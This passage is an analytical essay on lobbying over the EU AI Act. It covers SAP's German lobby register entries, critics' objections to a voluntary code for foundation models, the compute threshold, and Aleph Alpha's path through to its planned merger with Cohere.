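SAP's own written requests to German politicians are in the lobby register, where SAP has named specific laws since June 2024. In its first entry on the Act, Lobbyregister's *AI Act der Europäischen Union* (2024), SAP asked the government to clarify how the Act fits with the Data Act and EU data protection law. It also wanted a practical implementation in Germany, with no duties beyond those in the Act. It did not mention foundation models. The wording was unchanged on 27 January 2025 (Lobbyregister, 2025).

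Three weeks later SAP had rewritten it. The entry of 18 February, Lobbyregister's *SAP SE* (2025), calls for a "sensible" (*sinnvoll* in the German original) division of responsibilities between the providers of foundation models, the providers of AI systems and the users of those systems. It also calls for "sensible requirements for providers of foundation models" and clear definitions of whom the rules cover. SAP kept its request that Germany implement the Act one to one, without additions.

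SAP used the same words in March 2026 for a new draft of the German implementing law (Lobbyregister, *AI Act Durchführungsgesetz*, 2026). The wording was unchanged on 3 September 2026 (Lobbyregister, *SAP SE*, 2026).

The request is out of place because the Act itself sets the duties of model developers, and a German implementing law cannot. The request is probably best read as a general statement of SAP's position.

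It is also vague, because "sensible requirements" could be lighter than those in Article 53 or more precise. SAP attached no paper on the AI Act to its September 2026 entry that would clarify which it meant, though it attached six pages on the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. It listed the Digital Omnibus separately and described the package, but made no demand about it.

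SAP was much blunter about the Data Act, whose rules on switching cloud providers directly affect its main business. Lobbyregister's *Data Act der Europäischen Union* (2025) records that on 17 February 2025 SAP wanted the act suspended, revised or abolished. SAP dropped "abolished" the next day, and by September 2026 it asked only for revision or clarification. It did not ask for the AI Act to be abolished in any of these entries in the German register.

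The register also shows how much SAP spent on lobbying the German parliament and government, on all subjects together:

| Year of spending | Amount | Staff | Memberships when SAP reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | €2.20–2.21 million | 31 to 40 people | 60 |
| 2023 | €1.97–1.98 million | 4.46 full-time posts | 40 |
| 2025 | €1.59–1.60 million | 2.98 full-time posts | 49 (one listed twice) |

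Bitkom, the internet industry association eco and the engineering association VDMA are on all three lists of members. SAP declared lobbying costs of €400,000 to €499,999 and 7.25 full-time posts for Brussels in 2023, according to LobbyFacts. The Brussels figures come to less than €70,000 per post and the German ones to more than €400,000, so the two registers clearly count costs differently. Neither register shows how much SAP spent on lobbying over the AI Act.

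### Investor and customer at once

As a shareholder, SAP gains when the AI developers it has invested in have lower costs. But its stake in Aleph Alpha was probably tiny relative to its revenue. The reported €10 million, if right, equals less than three hours of SAP's revenue in the third quarter of 2024, which totaled €8.5 billion. The size of its investments in Anthropic and Cohere is unknown. A stake in Anthropic bought in 2023 would have risen greatly in value if SAP kept it, so SAP's interest as a shareholder may not have stayed small.

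SAP has an interest as a downstream provider across its whole product range. By October 2026 its Joule Studio gave customers access to more than 70 models, according to EconoTimes' *SAP Clients Weigh AI Model Origins as Governance Questions Grow*. Dominik Asam, SAP's finance chief, said customers regularly ask whether a model could send their data somewhere it should not go. SAP can answer for its own software but has to rely on what the developer discloses about the model.

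SAP's customers have their own duties under the AI Act when they use its assistant Joule. Dobler (2026) explained these to them in *Was gilt ab 2. August für Joule-Nutzer nach KI-Verordnung?*, shortly before transparency rules took effect. SAP has promised to give customers the information they need to understand their responsibilities. For high-risk functions, it has also promised controls on training data and technical documentation. If such a function runs on another company's model, that company holds much of the training data.

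Customers were also asking SAP to take responsibility for the language models it builds into its processes. *Commentary On Developments With EU AI Legislation*, published in E3 Magazine, which is aimed at SAP users, called on SAP to ensure "comprehensive monitoring" of these models.

Contracts can fill part of the gap. SAP is big enough to insist on documentation from a start-up like Aleph Alpha, but it has less leverage over Microsoft or Google, and with 70 models it would have to negotiate many times. A legal duty gives SAP a minimum level of documentation from every supplier, though it does not cover most open-source models. In the interview study *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), firms working with high-risk systems reported trouble getting compliance information, particularly for open-source models.

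SAP can therefore want both binding information duties and light rules, and it would have reason to even if it owned no shares in any developer. Documentation costs fairly little because the developer mostly writes down what it already knows, and every customer can use it. Audits or long risk assessments cost more, and the developer may raise its prices to cover them or release the model later in Europe. A buyer has to weigh higher prices and delays against the flaws that such checks would find.

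SAP's interests as a shareholder in Aleph Alpha conflict with its interests as a customer of model developers over who is responsible when a model is faulty. Any duty that the law does not place on the developer may fall on SAP or its customers. SAP might welcome that as a shareholder, but it should not as a company that sells software to most large firms in Europe.

### Klein's speeches and the register

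Taken literally, Klein's remark to CNBC contradicts the later register entries. A foundation model is the technology itself, so setting requirements for its provider means regulating the technology. Klein did say "if you *only* regulate technology", which would leave room for some rules on models, but a moment later he opposed regulating the technology at all.

SAP may have changed its position between October 2024 and February 2025. When Klein spoke, SAP's entry did not yet contain the passage on foundation models. But in the July 2025 interview, after the entry had changed, Klein still joined Busch in calling for a revision of the Act. The two positions are compatible if he wanted a lighter Act that kept some duties for developers, and the phrase "sensible requirements" is vague enough to include that.

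The speech and the entries are also linked in practice. If Europe regulated only outcomes, the rules would apply to companies like SAP before they applied to OpenAI or Aleph Alpha. SAP sells personnel software and, like the maker of the application system in Bitkom's example, would need to know how the underlying model behaves. SAP would therefore have a greater need for the information duties if Europe followed Klein's principle more strictly.

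The register is a better guide than Klein's remarks to what SAP wanted from legislators, because it records specific requests about specific laws, while Klein was speaking to a television audience the morning after SAP published its quarterly results. But the register's passage on foundation models dates from 2025, and SAP could have held a different view in 2023. It did already have a business interest in such rules that year. In July 2023 it was planning to build other companies' models into all its products, and the non-paper would have left it without an enforceable right to information about those models.

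## The critics' case and what happened afterwards

Many other European companies build on models they did not develop. Critics of the non-paper argued that a voluntary code would leave these companies worse off. They also accused Aleph Alpha and the French start-up Mistral of using privileged access to ministers to get such a code. Whether that accusation is true is a separate question from whether the code was a good idea.

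### Codes that nobody can enforce

On 28 November 2023 a group of AI experts warned the German government in a published letter that if the law left out foundation models, "a weakened or failed AI Act would be regarded as a historic failure". A week later, Jascha Bareis quoted the letter in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) and asked how a rule could be mandatory without enforcement or sanctions.

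Two legal scholars made the argument in more detail on 7 December, at a press briefing that the Science Media Center Germany published as *AI Act – aktueller Stand und Ausblick* (2023). Philipp Hacker of the European University Viadrina noted that Elon Musk had withdrawn Twitter from the EU's voluntary code on disinformation. Once a company leaves, Hacker said, regulators cannot act against it. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute called self-regulation a *lex imperfecta*, a rule that nobody can enforce, and said it only gave companies an incentive to ignore the rules.

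The example fits the non-paper, which let companies choose whether to sign. A closer parallel came in July 2025, when Meta declined to sign the Code of Practice while other large developers signed it, according to MLex's *Aleph Alpha signs EU’s code of practice for AI models* (2025). Meta still has to meet the Act's duties, because they bind every provider. Under the non-paper, a developer that didn't sign the code would have had no such duties.

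Hacker also thought the German and French governments had misjudged their own economies. He said the two countries had a few promising developers, but most European AI companies build on other firms' models or use quite different kinds of AI. If developers only regulate themselves, he argued, the burden moves to those companies, which cannot be sure of the quality of what they buy. Bareis said public agencies would bear this burden too. Wachter compared a flawed model to a mountain spring contaminated with lead, where it makes little sense to force a filter on every household and leave the spring untreated. She wanted duties for developers, companies that build on their models, and users.

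Hacker gave an estimate of the cost of compliance, which the industry associations had not done. He cited a study by The Future Society, a think tank, which put the cost of developing a top-class model at around €60 million and the cost of complying with Parliament's rules at about 1 per cent of that. He concluded that Aleph Alpha and Mistral could afford it. €600,000 was indeed affordable after a funding round of this size, but it was large relative to Aleph Alpha's revenue. The percentage would also be higher for cheaper models if some of the costs are fixed.

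The scholars overreached in places. Wachter argued that if a developer cannot foresee all the risks of its model, the technology must be high-risk by definition. That does not follow, since many unforeseen uses are harmless. Hacker had some sympathy for the governments' motive. He thought they wanted to signal to venture capitalists that Europe stood for more than regulation, but he would have done so with subsidies and "safe harbours", technical specifications that protect any company that follows them.

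### Twelve meetings

In March 2024, just before Parliament's final vote on the Act, the lobbying watchdogs LobbyControl (Germany), Corporate Europe Observatory (Brussels) and Observatoire des Multinationales (France) published their findings. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries (ministers' deputies) between June and November 2023, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz, Robert Habeck and Volker Wissing. In August Jonas Andrulis also attended the cabinet's retreat in Meseberg, where he met the entire government. Aleph Alpha first entered the German lobby register on 17 August (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026), after the period of the meetings had begun.

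The watchdogs' German evidence consists of these contacts and the lobbying papers LobbyControl obtained, in which Aleph Alpha asked for rules on applications only. Their evidence from Brussels is broader but has less to do with Aleph Alpha. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* used data scraped from the meetings that members of the European Parliament report, counting those whose title or related field mentioned AI. It found 277 in 2023 up to mid-October, two thirds of them with companies and trade associations. It also counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior Commission officials, 84 with industry and one with academics. Freedom of information requests to the Swedish government produced position papers from Google, Microsoft and Meta.

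Corporate Europe Observatory does not give the dates or subjects of Aleph Alpha's 12 meetings, and it prints no reply from the company or the German government. Some of the meetings may have been about investment or public contracts. The economy ministry (BMWK) had its own reasons to be seen with an AI company. In April 2023 an internal memo recommended "making the BMWK visible" in the field because the media were covering AI so widely.

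The findings prove that Aleph Alpha had exceptional access for a small company, but not that the government got its principle from Aleph Alpha. The principle could also have come from Bitkom, Microsoft or OpenAI. Microsoft told the Commission in March 2023 that regulation should focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", according to minutes that the watchdog obtained, and OpenAI had made the same argument before it released ChatGPT.

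The evidence on France is more direct. Mistral's main lobbyist, Cédric O, was a former secretary of state for digital affairs who had called for more regulation while in office. Stanislas Polu, founder of another French start-up, Dust, wrote after a dinner with President Macron that he had been able to say something and then "see the highest instance of the state make an announcement based on that". Someone with knowledge of the negotiations told Corporate Europe Observatory that Germany increasingly supported the French position. If so, some of the pressure on the German government may have come through the French government.

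The watchdogs also suspected, though it remains unproven, that Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft, which invested €15 million in the company in February 2024. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi had asked whether that deal was already being prepared during the negotiations, and Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to look into it.

### Whether the lobbying changed the law

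In a joint statement of 12 March 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory and its partners said that one-sided influence had left general-purpose AI "largely exempted" from the rules. Whether that is fair depends on the text one compares with the final Act:

| | Parliament, June 2023 | Non-paper, November 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding | Code of conduct, no sanctions at first | Binding, with fines |
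| Documentation | All models | Model card | All models, with an exception for open source |
| Assessing and reducing risks | All models | No fixed duty | Models with systemic risk |
| Checks on training data | All models | No fixed duty | Only a public summary of the content |
| Independent experts in testing | All models | None | No express duty |

The final Act is much lighter than Parliament's draft for a company like Aleph Alpha, which has to document its models and respect copyright but does not have to assess the models' risks to society. It is still much stricter than the non-paper. Hacker concluded the day before the deal that the three governments' fundamental opposition had apparently failed.

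Most of the relief for smaller developers came from the tiers. The negotiators moved towards these in October, before the three governments blocked the talks, so the blockade cannot have caused that step. Earlier lobbying may have contributed to it, as companies had been pressing Brussels and the national capitals since the summer. Microsoft, for example, argued that the Act should cover only the most capable models in a paper dated 13 October, four days before the first public reports of the tiered plan.

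Two later changes are more likely to have resulted from the blockade. Negotiators dropped the planned audits for the most powerful models and limited standardised evaluations to the top tier. Limiting the evaluations spared Aleph Alpha some work, but dropping the audits did not help it, because none of its models was near the top tier. Aleph Alpha was also not the obvious source of the demand to drop the audits, since in October it had publicly supported independent audits for closed models. Microsoft had asked negotiators to delete references to independent experts, and the US government had suggested that such experts need only be "sufficiently" independent.

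The funding round was announced too late to have created Germany's policy, which was already public in October. But the 12 meetings began in June, and the investors' talks with Aleph Alpha were under way by then, so both could have contributed to it. Germany's position had changed considerably since December 2022, when the governments' common position still included duties for general-purpose AI. Lobbying is a plausible reason for the shift, but so are the success of ChatGPT and the strictness of Parliament's draft.

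### The compute threshold

The watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in March 2024 that GPT-4 was the only system in the world above 10^25 FLOPs, the threshold for the AI Act's top tier. This was probably already wrong. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates how much computing power developers use, puts Google's Gemini Ultra, which went on sale that February, at about 5 × 10^25 FLOPs. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models that it believed were over the threshold.

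Hacker had worried that the threshold would be too high. The Spanish presidency's first figure, 10^26, would probably have missed GPT-4 and Gemini, and he doubted whether any model would ever reach it. He would have preferred 10^24. He defended computing power only as a rough indicator, which regulators need until researchers can reliably measure dangerous capabilities. He noted that the Act treats it as a presumption that the Commission or the developer can depart from. Wachter wanted the law to regulate models according to the harm they can do, whatever their size.

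In 2023, the industry complained that such a threshold would not last. Three years later, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures that partly support the complaint. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. He also reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the state of the art. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) relayed a clarification that this count includes the training after the first stage. A commenter there pointed out that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

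A threshold of 10^26 would therefore have missed some of the strongest models of 2026, unless they had enough business users to qualify under the draft's other criterion. The negotiators' decision to lower it tenfold has mattered a good deal. It is unclear how many of the Claude models fall below even 10^25, because Kaplan gives no exact numbers. He also wrote that outsiders have typically overestimated Anthropic's training compute, so counts like Epoch AI's may include a few models that are actually below the threshold.

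Computing power is still informative. Kaplan called it perhaps the most important resource in AI research, and a developer knows how much it has used before anyone tests the model. But a fixed threshold becomes a worse guide to capability each year, as developers get more out of the same computation. Kaplan was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a raw model predicts text. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more computing power, but it does not measure what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning, when developers train it to solve problems and write code. A legal threshold based on loss would therefore also miss some of a model's capability.

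### Aleph Alpha from 2024 to 2026

Four days after the December deal, Aleph Alpha (2023) "moderately" welcomed it. The company expected the late changes to prevent overregulation in certain areas, but still called rules stricter than those elsewhere a clear disadvantage for Europe as a location. Its founder, Andrulis, was more positive. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, he said the Act was fine in its current version and that "a lot of work led to significant improvements on the finish line".

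Within nine months Aleph Alpha had stopped competing to build the largest models. In the late summer of 2024 it launched PhariaAI, software that lets companies and public authorities develop and run AI applications under their own control. It came with two language models of 7 billion parameters each, a tenth of the size of the largest Luminous model. The company's roadmap had once included a model with 300 billion. According to The Decoder, chief research officer Yasser Jadidi said efficiency and specialisation mattered more than size, though the company did not rule out larger models. A press comment that Aleph Alpha quotes on its website described the change as a move from basic technology to applications.

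Aleph Alpha had itself become partly a downstream provider. When it signed the Code of Practice in July 2025, it accepted the chapters on transparency and copyright but not the one on systemic risk. This fit its new business, which included adapting other developers' models, according to *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The systemic-risk chapter covers duties that apply only to the top tier, so leaving it out was not an act of defiance.

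In April 2026 the Canadian developer Cohere, in which SAP had also invested, announced that it would take over Aleph Alpha. Europe Alternatives' *Aleph Alpha* reports that Cohere's shareholders were to hold about 90 per cent of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's about 10 per cent. The two companies signed the final agreement on 16 September. *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (Deutscher, 2026) valued the deal at $20 billion. Ten per cent of that is $2 billion, about four times the valuation under discussion for Aleph Alpha in the summer of 2023, so the early investors did well on paper.

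Cohere announced that the combined company will be called Cohere and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, while Heidelberg remains a research centre. Ilhan Scheer, one of Aleph Alpha's two chief executives, is to become the combined company's chief operating officer. The deal still needed final regulatory approvals when it was signed, and neither company appears to have announced since then that it has closed.

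On 3 October 2026 Aleph Alpha released Kolibri, a German and English model aimed at public administration and industry. According to Kumar (2026), in *Aleph Alpha Kolibri*, the company trained it from scratch in Germany and Finland and published it under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. Kolibri has 78 billion parameters but uses only about 3.5 billion of them for each token. By the usual rule of thumb, Aleph Alpha would have had to train it on some 480 trillion tokens to reach the Act's threshold, far more than is plausible. As an open model outside the top tier, Kolibri is probably also exempt from most of the documentation duties.

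According to LeMagIT's *Kolibri : Aleph Alpha lance un LLM dédié aux organisations allemandes* (2026), Kolibri was not the best-performing open model for reasoning, and its advantages were its command of German, efficiency and compliance with European law.

### Regulation, money and computing power

Germany still has a company that trains language models, but it is about to become the smaller part of a group with a Canadian majority. The light rules did not secure the independent national champion politicians had hoped for in 2023. It is harder to say whether stricter rules would have made things worse.

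The Act's duties for model developers can hardly have caused Aleph Alpha's move away from large models, because they began to apply only in August 2025, a year after the move. Expectation of the rules could have hurt the company earlier, since Andrulis said customers were already anticipating them in their contracts. But by December 2023 he knew roughly what the law would require, and he was content with it.

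Aleph Alpha's lack of money is a better explanation. Only €110 million of its headline funding of more than $500 million was equity, and Hacker contrasted even the full amount with the $13 billion that Microsoft had put into OpenAI. He also criticised Germany for failing to support LEAM, a proposed national initiative for large models that would have cost €200 million to €300 million. Aleph Alpha's revenue in 2023 was below €1 million, according to *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 中财网, whereas Cohere had reached $240 million in annual recurring revenue by 2026. In 2023 Aleph Alpha had no backing on the scale that Schwarz Group now plans for the merged company. Schwarz is to invest €500 million and supply computing power from its cloud business, and is building a data centre for 100,000 AI chips.

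Mistral is the best comparison because it is subject to the same European law. The week before the Cohere agreement, it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. This shows that a European developer could attract billions with binding duties in force, which the warnings of 2023 had made sound unlikely. One success does not prove that the rules are harmless, and Mistral might have grown faster without them.

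Regulation may even have helped Aleph Alpha find its niche. The company advertised its 2024 models as fully trained in accordance with European and national law, and it designed Kolibri with the AI Act in mind. Public authorities and regulated industries will pay for that assurance, and offering it is one of the few ways a small German developer can compete with much larger American ones. A voluntary code would have made compliance a weaker selling point, because competitors could have declined to sign it and still sold their models in Europe.
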